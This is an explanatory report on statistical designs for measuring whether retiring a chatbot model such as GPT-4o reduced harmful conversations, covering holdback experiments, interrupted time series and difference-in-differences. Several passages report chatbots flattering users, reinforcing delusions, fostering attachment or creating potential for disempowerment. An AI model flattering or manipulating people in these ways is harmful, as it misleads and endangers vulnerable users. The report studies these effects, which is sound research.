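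ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users in late 2025. If 0.1% of them, or 800,000 people, still used an old model, the company could split them at random into two groups of 400,000. The experiment could detect a fall of about 15–16% in harmful conversations if 0.15% of users had one each week, or about 5% if 1.5% did. The retirement of GPT-4o could therefore have been an informative experiment, even though its effect on ChatGPT's overall rate was almost certainly too small to detect.

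The number of people available is uncertain because OpenAI's figure of 0.1% was the share of users who chose GPT-4o each day. Fortune (2026) applied it to an estimated 100 million daily users and got about 100,000 people. With 50,000 people per group and a baseline rate of 0.15%, an experiment could reliably detect only a fall of about 41% or more.

A small holdback is also less precise than an even split. If the company kept only 5% of the 800,000 (40,000) on the old model, the smallest detectable fall would rise from about 15–16% to about 37%.

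These calculations assume perfect labels. With the imperfect classifier from the earlier example, detecting a drop from 0.07% to 0.035% would take about 284,000 conversations per group instead of 67,000. The experiment would need even more if many conversations came from the same people, because one person's conversations tend to resemble each other.

### Trials that measured people

Academic trials are far too small to count harmful conversations. At a weekly rate of 0.15%, about one person in a trial of 625 would be affected each week. Researchers have instead measured common experiences such as loneliness, which a company can't measure reliably from its logs.

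Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for 14 days or for one day. The control group gave them up for one day so that both groups would have a similar sense of taking part and differ less in dropout. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services.

Over the two weeks, loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group than in the one-day group. Two weeks after the experiment ended, the 14-day group was 0.16 standard deviations less lonely. Researchers conventionally call an effect of 0.2 standard deviations small. People in the 14-day group also saw others in person more often, and some described asking family or colleagues for help they would normally have sought from a chatbot. Their emotional state did not measurably improve.

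This is not evidence that losing GPT-4o made people less lonely. People who give up every AI assistant have to ask a colleague, search the web or do without, but those who lose one model get another in the same chat window, so they may not gain any benefit that comes from turning to people instead of a chatbot. Participants in the experiment also gave up AI voluntarily, temporarily and for pay, whereas GPT-4o's users lost it permanently and against their will.

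Productivity was the most frequent use of ChatGPT for 84% of participants, and only 3.2% of the conversations collected concerned relationships or personal reflection. Zhao and colleagues admitted only people who would give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded many of the most attached users. Someone who depends on a model for comfort might react in the opposite way.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. All nine conditions used GPT-4o, so the trial did not compare models.

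Fang and colleagues' trial can compare ways of using GPT-4o, but not GPT-4o with another model or with no chatbot. On average, participants became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less. The researchers caution that holidays or the season could explain both changes, because nobody went without a chatbot.

People who spent more time with ChatGPT ended the trial lonelier and more dependent on it, but the researchers did not randomise time spent. Loneliness may have led people to chat more, or something else may have caused both. Fang and colleagues also adjusted some of the comparisons between voice and text for daily use. This can bias a randomised comparison because the assigned mode itself affected daily use, which was 4.35 minutes with text and 6.16 with the engaging voice.

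Averages in such trials can also hide effects on the people of most concern. *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (OpenAI and MIT Media Lab, 2025) reports that emotionally expressive use was concentrated in a small group, even among heavy users of voice mode.

Another experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues comes closer to testing the replacement of a sycophantic model. For three weeks, 1,364 Americans either discussed personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or had no chatbot. Users of the sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-world social contact slightly lower than users of the neutral one (5.51 compared with 5.70 out of 7), but did not spend measurably less time with other people. Unlike OpenAI's published A/B results, the experiment randomly varied how agreeable the chatbot was and then measured outcomes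 for users, although the chatbots differed only in their instructions.

### Time, switching and dropout

A three-week experiment may be too short to measure the lasting effect of replacing a model. In *Novelty and Primacy*, Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues (2021) distinguish two ways people's responses to a product can change over time. Interest in something new can fade (a novelty effect), or use can grow as people learn what it offers (a primacy effect). After a model is replaced, users might test the new one, complain about it and then resume their old habits, so results from the first week could poorly predict behaviour in the third month.

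In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) altered the internal workings of an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, to make versions that encouraged or discouraged a relationship with the user to varying degrees. They assigned these versions to 2,028 British adults for four weeks. At first, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth session, this advantage had fallen to 4 points.

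Attachment, by contrast, increased. Participants' sadness at the end of conversations grew, and it grew more steeply with the relationship-seeking versions. Most of the rise came in the final week, when people were about to lose daily access. A company that announces a model's retirement may therefore cause some distress before removing it, and measurements from the notice period would not reflect normal use of the old model.

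Technology companies seldom run experiments long enough to see such patterns. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 13 organisations in which most experiments lasted two weeks or less. The paper also draws on a workshop of 26 experts, who thought effects rarely change direction later, although changes to content quality were an exception.

Facebook left a random group of users with fewer of the ranking rules that demote clickbait and other low-quality posts. After a month these users were more active than others, but after two years they were less active. A short A/B test would therefore have favoured the weaker protections. It is unknown whether chatbots follow the same pattern, though HH's early popularity is consistent with it.

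Longer experiments give people more time to get around their group assignment. A user who loses GPT-4o can reach it through the API, borrow someone else's account or open a second one that happens to keep it. Analysts should still count these users in their assigned group, because they are probably the most attached to the model, but this makes the measured effect smaller. If a withdrawal halves the risk but a fifth of the withdrawal group keeps using the old model, the measured fall is 40%. Detecting a 40% fall from a base rate of 0.15% takes about 52,000 users per group, compared with 31,000 for a 50% fall.

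Moves to another company's chatbot are harder to account for because they look like a reduction in harmful conversations in the first company's logs. Zhao and colleagues could detect ChatGPT messages from any device on a participant's account, but they relied on participants to report using other assistants outside the blocked browser. A company would similarly have to survey both groups, including users who had left.

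Dropout can undo the balance that randomisation created. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, 85.9% of the 14-day group completed the final survey, compared with 74.3% of the one-day group. The bonus may explain the gap, since it was $80 for complying for 14 days and $5.71 for complying for one day. Among those who finished, compliance was lower in the 14-day group (81%) than in the one-day group (92%).

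To match the one-day group's completion rate, analysts would have to discard roughly 14% of the people who finished in the 14-day group. If those were the loneliest or the least lonely, the group's average could shift by about 0.25 standard deviations, which is more than the effect itself. That worst case is unlikely, and it ignores the data on each person's loneliness at the start. Zhao and colleagues got similar results when they weighted the data to account for dropout, but weighting can correct only for differences they had measured.

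A chatbot company would face a similar problem with higher stakes. People who lose a model they love may cancel their subscriptions, while those who keep it wouldn't have that reason to leave. Comparing only the remaining users would therefore be misleading, even if a lottery decided who kept the model.

### Leaving people on a model thought harmful

A holdback deliberately leaves some people with a model that the company believes is worse for them, and some of the harmful conversations that result could involve suicide. In the sample-size example, if a new model would halve a weekly rate of 0.15%, about 23 people in a holdback of 31,000 would have a harmful conversation each week that the new model would have prevented. If it would cut the rate by only a tenth, the number would be about 150 a week in a holdback of a million.

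The objection is stronger when users have not consented. Zhao and colleagues' participants agreed to take part and could weigh the payment against the inconvenience. Kirk and colleagues also obtained consent and monitored their participants' welfare throughout. Companies usually run A/B tests without telling the individual users in them, so people in a holdback would not know that the company suspected their model of harming them and could not ask to leave.

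The argument for a holdback is that the company may be wrong. If nobody knows whether a withdrawal helps or hurts a particular group, moving everyone at once also risks their safety, and it removes the comparison that would reveal a mistake. In its experiment, Facebook gave random users weaker protections for two years, but this is a poor moral precedent for suicide risk because clickbait is a much lesser harm.

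OpenAI would have had difficulty using this objection against a brief experiment with GPT-4o. It had let paying users choose the model for six months after replacing it for everyone else, and then gave 15 days' notice before retiring it. During those 15 days, it could have removed GPT-4o from a random half of the model's users and compared them with the other half. No one would have had the model for longer than they actually did. Objections would instead have come from people who lost a source of support with less warning than others.

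Either design would be easier to defend if both groups had the same routing and crisis safeguards, and if people outside the company monitored the results and could stop the experiment early. Excluding people who have shown signs of crisis would protect them, but researchers would then not learn what happens to the people the experiment is mainly about. Asking for volunteers would solve the problem of consent, though the results would then apply only to people willing to have their model chosen at random.

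How long a holdback can be justified depends on how strong the other evidence is. By February 2026, tests of GPT-4o gave good reason to think that it reinforced delusions more than its successors did, while the evidence on requests for dangerous material was mixed. A retirement staggered over a few weeks is therefore reasonable, but a holdback of many months is hard to defend for anyone with signs of psychosis or mania, even though a long comparison would be most informative about these users.

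## Before-and-after trends within one service

OpenAI retired GPT-4o without a randomised comparison, so researchers have to rely largely on records from before and after. Comparing the average rate of harmful conversations in the two periods ignores any rise or fall that was already under way. To account for that trend, researchers can use an interrupted time series. They estimate the trend before the switch, project it forward to approximate what would have happened without the switch, and measure how far the rate in later weeks differs from the projection.

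*Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions* (Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini, 2016) demonstrates the method on Italy's ban on smoking in public places, which began on 10 January 2005. The data cover 59 months of hospital admissions for acute coronary events, such as heart attacks. After the ban, the admission rate was about 11% lower than the earlier trend predicted, with a 95% interval of about 8% to 14%. Adjusting for the seasons and for extra month-to-month variation hardly changed the estimate but widened the interval to about 5% to 16%.

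### Level, trend, jump and change of slope

The usual model, called a segmented regression, fits one straight line before the switch and another after it:

*rate in week t = β₀ + β₁ × t + β₂ × D + β₃ × (t − T) × D + error*

T is the week of the switch, and D is 0 before the switch and 1 from that week on. β₀ is the rate at week 0, and β₁ is its weekly change before the switch. β₂ is the immediate change at the switch. β₃ is the change in slope, so the rate changes by β₁ + β₃ a week afterwards. The estimated effect k weeks after the switch is β₂ + β₃k.

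In an invented example, 150 of every 100,000 users have a harmful conversation in week 0, and the rate rises by 1 a week. The company withdraws a model in week 26. The rate immediately drops by 20, then rises by only 0.5 a week, so the change in level, β₂, is −20 and the change in slope, β₃, is −0.5. The average rate is 162.5 in the 26 weeks before the withdrawal and 162.25 in the 26 weeks from then on, so comparing the averages shows almost no change. But by week 51 the withdrawal has cut the rate by 16%, to 168.5 from the 201 it would have reached on the old trend. If the rate had been falling beforehand, comparing the averages would have made even a useless withdrawal look helpful.

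Studies write the last term differently, so readers need to check which form a study uses before interpreting β₂. The formula above follows *Effect estimates can be accurately calculated with data digitally extracted*, which multiplies the change in slope by the time since the switch. Lopez Bernal and colleagues multiply it by t instead, so their β₂ is the gap between the two lines at week 0, long before the switch. In the example, β₂ would then be −7, and a reader who took that for the immediate effect would miss most of it.

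Existing trends also affect studies that compare equal periods before and after a release. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, 2026) makes this comparison using Reddit posts about chatbots. Between late 2022 and late 2025, the negative share of posts about OpenAI rose by 0.116 percentage points a week. If the paper had used eight-week periods, that trend alone would have added about 0.9 points to the negative share after each release. On average, the share fell by 0.5 points around OpenAI's releases, so the releases may have been received better than the raw difference suggests.

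The projection depends on the assumption that the old trend would have continued. A longer history gives a more precise estimate of that trend, but Lopez Bernal and colleagues warn against including periods when the trend was different. This is a problem for ChatGPT, whose users and uses changed greatly within a year.

### User counts and correlated weeks

The regression has to use rates rather than counts, because growth in the number of users would otherwise look like a steep upward trend in harm. If that growth slowed after the withdrawal, the withdrawal would seem to have helped.

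Lopez Bernal and colleagues put the population into the model as an "offset", which turns counts into rates:

*log(expected number affected) = log(number of users) + β₀ + β₁ × t + β₂ × D + …*

The coefficients now describe percentage changes. For example, a β₂ of −0.112 multiplies the rate by 0.894, which is the 11% fall in the Italian study. The offset corrects for the number of users, but a change in who they are can still produce a jump or a new slope.

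This kind of model, a Poisson regression, assumes that counts vary only as much as they would by chance. For 1.2 million affected users, that would be about 1,100 people from one week to the next, or 0.09%. Holidays, exams and news surely cause larger swings. Analysts who don't allow for these swings will find almost any small change statistically significant.

Neighbouring weeks also tend to resemble each other. A lawsuit in the news may raise the number of conversations about suicide for a month, and treating those four high weeks as independent evidence exaggerates how much the data can show. A common remedy is to model the error as partly carried over:

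*error this week = ρ × error last week + new random variation*

If ρ, the correlation between one week and the next, is 0.5, then 24 weeks of data estimate an average about as precisely as 8 independent weeks would. *The use of segmented regression in analysing interrupted time series studies* describes adjusting for this correlation as usually necessary. Lopez Bernal and colleagues found little correlation left in the Italian data after accounting for the seasons, but they recommend always checking for it.

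### OpenAI's reduction of 65% to 80%

The most prominent before-and-after result for ChatGPT is OpenAI's October 2025 estimate that replies in live traffic fell short of its guidelines 65% to 80% less often. The baseline is the 15 August version of GPT-5, so the figure can't show whether replacing GPT-4o worked. It also measures only the replies, so it would be the same if twice as many users had been in distress.

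The live estimate of a 65% reduction also cannot be combined with the clinicians' comparison, in which the October GPT-5 gave 39% fewer undesired replies than GPT-4o on psychosis, mania and similar emergencies. If GPT-4o gave 100 undesired replies, the October version would give 61. If that was 65% fewer than the August version gave, the August version would have given about 174, far more than GPT-4o. That contradicts OpenAI's claim in August that GPT-5 had cut "non-ideal" replies in such emergencies by more than 25%. The most likely explanation is that the figures measure different things. The clinicians judged a set of difficult cases, whereas the live estimate counts every reply that does not fully comply with OpenAI's guidelines.

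At the same time, OpenAI expanded access to crisis hotlines, routed sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones and added reminders to take breaks. It credits the 65% fall for suicide and self-harm to "additional safeguards and the improved model" together. If the sample included people who had selected GPT-4o, routing alone could have improved the figure, because GPT-5 would have written some of the replies that GPT-4o used to write.

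OpenAI did not publish weekly rates, so nobody outside the company can tell whether failures were already becoming rarer. A steady fall of 5% a week would reduce failures by about 40% over the ten weeks between the August release and the announcement. The reduction is probably too large for such a trend to explain fully, and OpenAI's tests on fixed messages also showed a big improvement. Together, these results are reasonable evidence that ChatGPT replied better in October than in August.

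### A rising trend in Claude feedback

In a longer series published by Anthropic, Sharma and colleagues rated 563,612 Claude conversations from October 2024 to November 2025 for disempowerment potential. They define a person as disempowered in a situation to the extent that the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values.

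A chat log seldom shows what someone truly values, so the researchers rated only the potential for disempowerment. They give the example of a doctor, who controls a patient's access to medicines and much of what the patient knows about their own health. That control creates the potential for disempowerment even when the doctor acts well. Someone who lets Claude write every message to a partner could therefore get a high rating without being harmed.

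The sample contained nearly 43,000 conversations per full month, all of which users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. Moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common over the period, though it stayed below 10% of these conversations. The sharpest rise came around June 2025, soon after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 in late May. Signs that users had actually adopted a distorted belief also became more common from June, appeared in about 1% of conversations by August and then partly declined.

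High-risk topics, such as mental health and personal relationships, made up a growing share of the feedback. This shift does not explain the whole rise in disempowerment potential, because it also rose within those topics. But the topics are broad, so the conversations within each may have become more serious.

Sharma and colleagues do not attribute the trend to the new models. They could not tell whether users had become more vulnerable or only more open, and they point out that better models may change who gives feedback. If Claude makes fewer coding mistakes, fewer programmers click thumbs down, and personal conversations become a larger share of the sample even if they are no more common in Claude's traffic. Software development's share of the feedback did shrink.

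The share of thumbs-up ratings also rose, from 76% in October 2024 to 84% a year later. But it barely changed (81.5% to 82.3%) between May and June 2025, when disempowerment potential rose most sharply. By this crude measure, the sample did not change abruptly at that point.

The researchers' other reason is that the increase took several months, whereas they would expect a sudden step if the release alone were responsible. Monthly data can blur a step, but only within the month of the release. If a release on 22 May immediately raised a rate from 4% to 6%, May would average about 4.6%, because the new model ran for 10 of its 31 days, and June would show the full 6%. A rise that continues into August needs some further explanation.

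A new model could still contribute to a gradual rise, because people may switch to it over time, learn over weeks to confide in it, or recommend it to friends who want the same kind of conversation. An immediate change in replies to all users is unlikely to be the only cause of such a rise, but slow effects of the release are hard to distinguish from a trend that would have occurred anyway.

Comparing the series with another one that is also rising does not solve this. Sharma and colleagues report that disempowerment potential in mental health conversations was higher in months when the topic was more popular, with a correlation of 0.92. Any two quantities that climb fairly steadily over 14 months will correlate strongly, even if they are unrelated. The researchers say they can't rule out other causes.

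### Character.AI reviews and GPT updates

A service that changes often has many switch dates to study instead of one. Munira and Manikonda (2026), in *The Day My Chatbot Changed*, studied Character.AI, an app for talking to AI characters. They matched 210,840 Google Play reviews, posted between May 2023 and September 2025, to the app version active at the time. They then compared each version's average star rating with the previous version's and called a change of more than 0.3 stars a "shock".

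Ratings rose and fell with no steady trend, and the falls were often larger than the rises. One- and two-star reviews of shock versions used only slightly angrier and sadder language than those of other versions. Most complaints were about content filters, login failures, advertising, poor memory and declining quality. A smaller group of reviewers wrote about loneliness, addiction or harm to their mental health.

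Treating a shock as the effect of an update assumes that similar people reviewed both versions and that nothing else changed. The threshold is also the same however many reviews a version has. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 stars, the average ratings of two versions with 50 reviews each would differ by more than 0.3 stars about a third of the time by chance. Character.AI can also replace a model without releasing a new version of the app, because its models run on the company's servers.

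Even a real fall in ratings could result from an update that blocked more harmful conversations, since many reviewers were angry about filters. The study shows that users notice changes and often resent them, but it can't show whether any version led to more or fewer harmful conversations.

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) suspected that chatbots learn opinions from users and feed them back, which would gradually narrow the range of ideas people write about. They used WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had over a year on a website offering access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They scored the diversity of concepts in users' messages from 0 (all identical) to 1 (all unrelated), then used a regression kink design to look for changes in the slope of this score at GPT updates.

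For concepts about morality, politics and religion, diversity turned downward at all three updates that could be tested. The result for one GPT-3.5 update depended on the measure of diversity used. Among the most active 1% of users, all six measures pointed downward after updates, but only two results were statistically significant.

This design assumes that everything else affecting the outcome changes smoothly through the switch date. The publicity around a model launch breaks that assumption, which is why Tribbia rejects the closely related approach of looking for a sudden jump. Qiu and colleagues partly avoided this by using the dates when the website switched models, which usually came after OpenAI's own releases. Some developers of apps that used GPT-4o through the API will also have switched at a different time from the publicity, so their records could provide a cleaner test than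 ChatGPT's.

Qiu and colleagues describe their evidence as early-stage and are not certain why diversity dropped. The GPT-4 data also have a four-month gap. Most importantly, the variety of ideas in someone's messages does not measure distress, so the study is useful for research on model withdrawals mainly because of its design.

### When the change has no single date

A segmented regression requires the date on which the new model replaced the old one, and this can differ between users because companies often move them in batches. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) put questions to chatbots over 30 days, during which the French company Mistral was moving accounts to a redesigned service. According to Mistral's release notes, the process began on 14 September 2026, but the researchers' account moved on 27 September. The chatbot's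 comments then roughly tripled in length and its judgements became more cautious. Using the release-note date would have placed the change 13 days too early for that account.

Because such a rollout reaches users on different days, a sharp jump becomes a slope in data combined across millions of accounts. The company can avoid this by counting each user's weeks from the day that user's model changed. Outsiders, who don't know those days, can treat the rollout as a separate period, as Lopez Bernal and colleagues suggest.

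The notice period before a retirement is a misleading baseline. Suppose 1.5% of GPT-4o's users normally had a harmful conversation each week, the announcement raised this to 2%, and it returned to 1.5% after the retirement. A comparison with the notice period would show a fall of a quarter, although the rate was the same as before the announcement. Analysts should therefore estimate the earlier trend from data that end on 28 January, the day before the announcement. They can report the notice period separately, since any distress the announcement caused is part of the harm done by the withdrawal.

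Routing creates the opposite problem, because it can prevent many of the harmful conversations before the model is retired. Suppose GPT-4o's users had 1,000 harmful conversations a week and, starting in October, routing prevented 600 of them. Retiring the model in February could then prevent at most 400 more a week. The drop in February could therefore be small even if GPT-4o was very harmful without routing. Kirgis and colleagues note that outsiders can't test the router at scale through the API, so only OpenAI can work out how many harmful conversations routing had already prevented.

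Safeguards introduced after the switch also make before-and-after trends harder to interpret, as a study of the GPT-5 launch illustrates. In *Large Language Lovers*, Lee, Bo and colleagues (2026) ran an interrupted time series analysis on 41,867 posts and comments from r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a Reddit forum for people with AI partners. They scored how pleasant the words were each day, with 7 August 2025 as the switch date. The score changed little at the launch, but its trend reversed from a rise of about 0.017 every 100 days to a fall of about 0.033.

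Lee and colleagues suggest that GPT-5 made the forum's discussion more negative. Some of the decline may instead be due to the safety routing that OpenAI was testing by late September. Threads about rerouting were 1.1 standard deviations more negative than the rest of the forum, compared with 0.3 for threads about how model changes affected companions' replies. The regression has only one switch date, so its estimate of GPT-5's effect includes complaints about routing.

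The way the researchers collected posts could also have distorted the trend. They started from Reddit's lists of the highest-scoring and newest posts, and gathered the data between October and December. Posts from before the launch would therefore tend to be popular, while later posts would include many ordinary ones.

### GPT-4o's several dates as repeated tests

OpenAI removed GPT-4o, restored it for some users and then removed it again. A change in harmful conversations at each of these dates would have its own rival explanations, but the dates together could provide a much stronger test. Lopez Bernal and colleagues recommend designs in which an intervention begins and later ends, so that researchers can check whether its effect reverses, and OpenAI unintentionally created something similar.

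| Change | Prediction if GPT-4o makes harmful conversations more common | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 24–29 April 2025: a more sycophantic version arrives and leaves | A rise, then a fall | Users testing the flattery |
| 7 August: GPT-5 becomes the default | A fall | Launch publicity and the summer holidays |
| 8–12 August: GPT-4o returns for paying users | A rise among paying users | Protest and relief at its return |
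| 3 October: GPT-5 Instant takes over routed messages | A fall among people who select GPT-4o | The update to GPT-5 Instant |
| 13 February 2026: OpenAI retires GPT-4o | A further fall in the same group | The announcement and Valentine's Day |

A steady trend can't explain a rate that falls, rises and falls again on the predicted dates. If each of the six predicted movements were equally likely to go either way, the probability of all six being right by chance would be 1 in 64. The true probability is higher because the tests are not fully independent. For example, publicity accompanied most of the changes and could have affected the counts in similar ways. The April test also concerns an unusually sycophantic version, so it can show that sycophancy matters, but not that the ordinary GPT-4o was worse than its successor.

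For the August tests, analysts should follow everyone who paid for ChatGPT and often used GPT-4o in July, whether or not they selected GPT-4o again. Following only those who went back would skew the sample toward the people most attached to it. The tests must also use an outcome that can change within a few days. The quality of replies can improve within hours of a switch, but a delusion built up over months will probably outlast a few days without GPT-4o.

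The dates are also close together. About 14 weeks passed between the April rollback and the launch of GPT-5, 8 more before the October update, and another 19 before the retirement. GPT-5.3 Instant was in service within three weeks of the retirement, which leaves very little time to observe the effect of the retirement alone.

Lopez Bernal and colleagues set no minimum number of observations, but a short series gives a poor projection. If weekly rates scatter independently around a straight trend by about 5%, a rate projected 12 weeks past the end of 26 weeks of earlier data has a margin of error of about 7% either way. With 8 weeks of earlier data, the margin is about 30%. Daily data would help measure a sudden jump, but seven readings from one week contain little information about a trend that takes months to emerge.

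Having many dates also gives an analyst more chances to find something by accident. Eight possible switch dates and three possible patterns (a jump, a change of slope or both) make 24 tests. If the tests were independent and nothing had changed, the chance of at least one "significant" result at the usual 5% level would be about 71%. Lopez Bernal and colleagues therefore advise researchers to decide what kind of change they expect before they look at the outcome. For GPT-4o, researchers would record the size and timing of each predicted change, in a table like the one above, before anyone opens the logs.

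OpenAI has not published the weekly rates that these tests require. If it did, analysts could also run the same regression on dates when nothing happened. Suppose they tried 50 such dates and found a drop at least as large as February's at 10 of them. Ordinary variation would then produce such a drop about one time in five, so February's drop alone would be weak evidence that the retirement had an effect.

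## Comparisons with users who were not affected

Even with a long record of one service's weekly rates, researchers can't separate the effect of retiring a model from the effects of other events in the same week. Users who kept their model can provide a comparison, because they lived through the same news and holidays. In a difference-in-differences study, researchers subtract the change in these users' rate from the change in the affected users' rate.

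### Subtracting the other group's change

In an invented example, 1.2% of a model's users have a harmful conversation each week before the company retires it, and 0.9% do afterwards. Over the same period, the rate among users of other models rises from 0.20% to 0.22%. The estimated effect on the people who lost the model is:

*(0.9 − 1.2) − (0.22 − 0.20) = −0.32 percentage points*

A plain before-and-after comparison gives −0.30. The extra 0.02 comes from assuming that the affected users' rate would have risen as much as everyone else's, to 1.22%, if they had kept the model.

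Under this assumption, called parallel trends, the two groups may have very different levels of risk, but without the retirement their risk would have changed by the same amount. Renson and Westreich (2025), in *What makes a study design quasi-experimental?*, show that this is the same as assuming that the gap between the groups would have stayed constant. In the example, the gap shrinks from 1 percentage point to 0.68, and the whole reduction of 0.32 points counts as the effect of the retirement. The method also requires that people don't react to the change before it happens, so for GPT-4o's retirement, the "before" period has to end before the announcement.

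Researchers cannot check parallel trends directly because they cannot observe how affected users' conversations would have changed if the model had not been withdrawn or replaced. For this reason, Renson and Westreich object to calling the method quasi-experimental. They think the label gives a study credibility that researchers should earn by defending their assumptions.

The assumption also depends on whether changes are measured in percentage points or as relative changes. Other users' rate rose by 0.02 percentage points, which was a 10% increase. The same rise in points would have taken the affected users from 1.2% to 1.22%, while a 10% increase would have taken them to 1.32%.

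| Assumed trend without the retirement | Expected rate | Effect in points | Effect in per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same rise in points | 1.22% | −0.32 | −26% |
| Same percentage rise | 1.32% | −0.42 | −32% |

(The number 32 appears in both rows by coincidence.) The choice of scale can even affect whether a retirement seems to help. If the affected users' rate had gone from 1.2% to 1.25%, subtraction would show a rise of 0.03 points relative to the unaffected users, but the ratio would show a fall of 5%.

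Roth and Sant'Anna (2020) proved in *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?* that the scale used to measure each person's outcome doesn't matter in essentially three situations: treatment is as good as random, outcomes would have been stable anyway, or the population is a mixture of the two. Yes-or-no outcomes are a special case because recoding each person's 0 or 1 makes no difference. But researchers here must still choose between differences and ratios of the groups' rates.

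The better scale depends on the circumstances. *Does TikTok Promote or Cannibalize Music Streaming?* (2024) favours proportional trends because some songs are much more popular than others, so equal absolute changes would be implausible. Similarly, a news story that makes people in distress 10% more likely to write about their distress would raise a high rate by more points than a low one. But a classifier update that wrongly flags another 0.02% of users would add about the same number of points to both. Analysts can check on which scale the groups moved together in earlier months, and report the results on both scales.

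Researchers can also test how wrong the assumption would have to be for the effect to disappear. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) reviews several such sensitivity checks. In the example, the effect disappears only if the affected users' rate would have fallen by 0.30 points without the retirement. If the two groups' trends might have differed by up to 0.1 points without the retirement, the effect lies between −0.22 and −0.42 points.

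### Who could be compared with GPT-4o's users

For the February 2026 retirement, the closest comparison group is paying users who were already on newer models. They had the same app and similar subscriptions, but they hadn't chosen GPT-4o. People who selected it for every new chat may have been growing more attached to it, or recovering from a bad period, and either would give their rate of harmful conversations a different trend from the comparison group's.

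Emotional use of ChatGPT appears to have been growing well before GPT-4o was retired. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) found that personal and emotional disclosures rose from 16% of Reddit posts about daily or repeated ChatGPT use before GPT-4o's release to 28.8% after it. If the people who stayed with GPT-4o were becoming more dependent while others were not, a difference-in-differences study would understate the benefit of retiring the model.

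The comparison group's model changed too. OpenAI adjusted GPT-5.2 Instant three days before it retired GPT-4o. If that made GPT-5.2 Instant safer, the rate of harmful conversations among its existing users would have fallen. Analysts would then wrongly assume that the rate among GPT-4o's users would have fallen as much without the switch, and would again understate the benefit. They would also have to exclude people who used the other models OpenAI retired on the same day as GPT-4o.

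Choosing comparison users with an equally high rate of harmful conversations can make the comparison less accurate. *Confounding and regression adjustment in difference‐in‐differences studies* reports that matching on earlier outcomes sometimes creates bias through regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high values to fall back toward the average. Suppose the matched GPT-5 users had a rate of 1.2% last month but usually have a rate of 0.4%. When they return to 0.4%, their rate falls by 0.8 points. If the rate among the retired model's users falls by only 0.3 points, the retirement seems to have raised it by 0.5 points.

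Subscription plans offer a comparison for August 2025, when free users lost GPT-4o for good and paying users got it back within days. According to OpenAI's release notes, it returned only as an option in the model picker. If 5% of paying users selected it, comparing everyone on the two plans would show only a twentieth of the effect. The contrast would be strong if GPT-4o had returned as the paying users' default, as Keeman and Keeman report. The following February, some organisations kept GPT-4o for seven more weeks, but only inside custom GPTs, and people probably confide less in a tool supplied by their employer or university.

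Signed-out visitors are another possible comparison group, since they did not move to GPT-5 Instant until 22 October, about 11 weeks after account holders got the new default. But without accounts, OpenAI can't easily follow the same visitors over time. Other countries can't serve as a comparison for February, because OpenAI retired the model everywhere at once. They could serve as one for August only if the rollout reached some countries much later than others.

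Users of another company's chatbot, such as Claude, could serve as a comparison group because they would experience the same season and much of the same news. But people who lose GPT-4o may move to that chatbot, which would distort the comparison. Suppose two chatbots each have a million users, 2,000 of whom have a harmful conversation each week. One retires a model, and 200 of the users who have harmful conversations move to the other chatbot and continue having them. The first chatbot's rate falls from 0.20% to 0.18%, and the second's rises to 0.22%. Difference-in-differences gives a fall of 0.04 percentage points, twice the fall in the first chatbot's own rate, although just as many people have harmful conversations as before.

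New users can distort any of these comparisons. *Difference-in-Differences with Compositional Changes* (Sant'Anna and Xu, 2023) gives the example of research on Napster, an early music-sharing service. Internet users became more varied over the years studied, and later arrivals included more households unwilling to pay much for music, so researchers could attribute too much of the fall in music sales to Napster.

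The same could happen with the unaffected users in the first example. Suppose the rate among long-standing users rose from 0.20% to 0.25%, and newcomers with a rate of 0.10% made up a fifth of the later group. The overall figure would still be 0.22%, but the correct effect would be −0.35 points, or a 40% fall. Analysts who can't follow a fixed set of accounts and have only separate samples from each period can use Sant'Anna and Xu's test, which compares an estimate that allows for a changing population with one that doesn't.

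### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

A cleaner interruption occurred in June 2026. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, and three days later a US export control directive cut off access for all customers, whatever they used the model for, until 1 July. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) used this interruption to study programmers. Its outcome is unrelated to distress, but a chatbot study could copy much of its design.

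Hua compared 297 developers who had used Fable 5 during its first three days with 8,908 who never used Fable 5 but did use Claude Opus 4.8, the strongest model still available. Hua measured the share of pull requests (proposed changes to a software project) that developers merged into the project within seven days.

| Phase | Dates in 2026 | Share of the 297 developers' sampled pull requests naming Fable 5 |
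|---|---|---|
| Before release | 26 May – 9 June | – |
| Available | 9–12 June | 82.3% |
| Suspended | 15–30 June | 0.9% |
| Restored | 2–15 July | 26.9% |

Hua left out the days just after each switch because developers might have written the code from those days with the previous model. Hua adjusted for lasting differences between developers and for anything that affected everyone on the same day, then compared the suspension with the average of the two phases when Fable 5 was available. The merge rate was 1.4 percentage points higher with access, with a 95% interval from 1.4 points lower to 4.3 points higher. Developers used Fable 5 for only some of their work, so Hua also estimated the effect for each pull request that did use it. That estimate was 2.7 points, and both estimates were compatible with zero.

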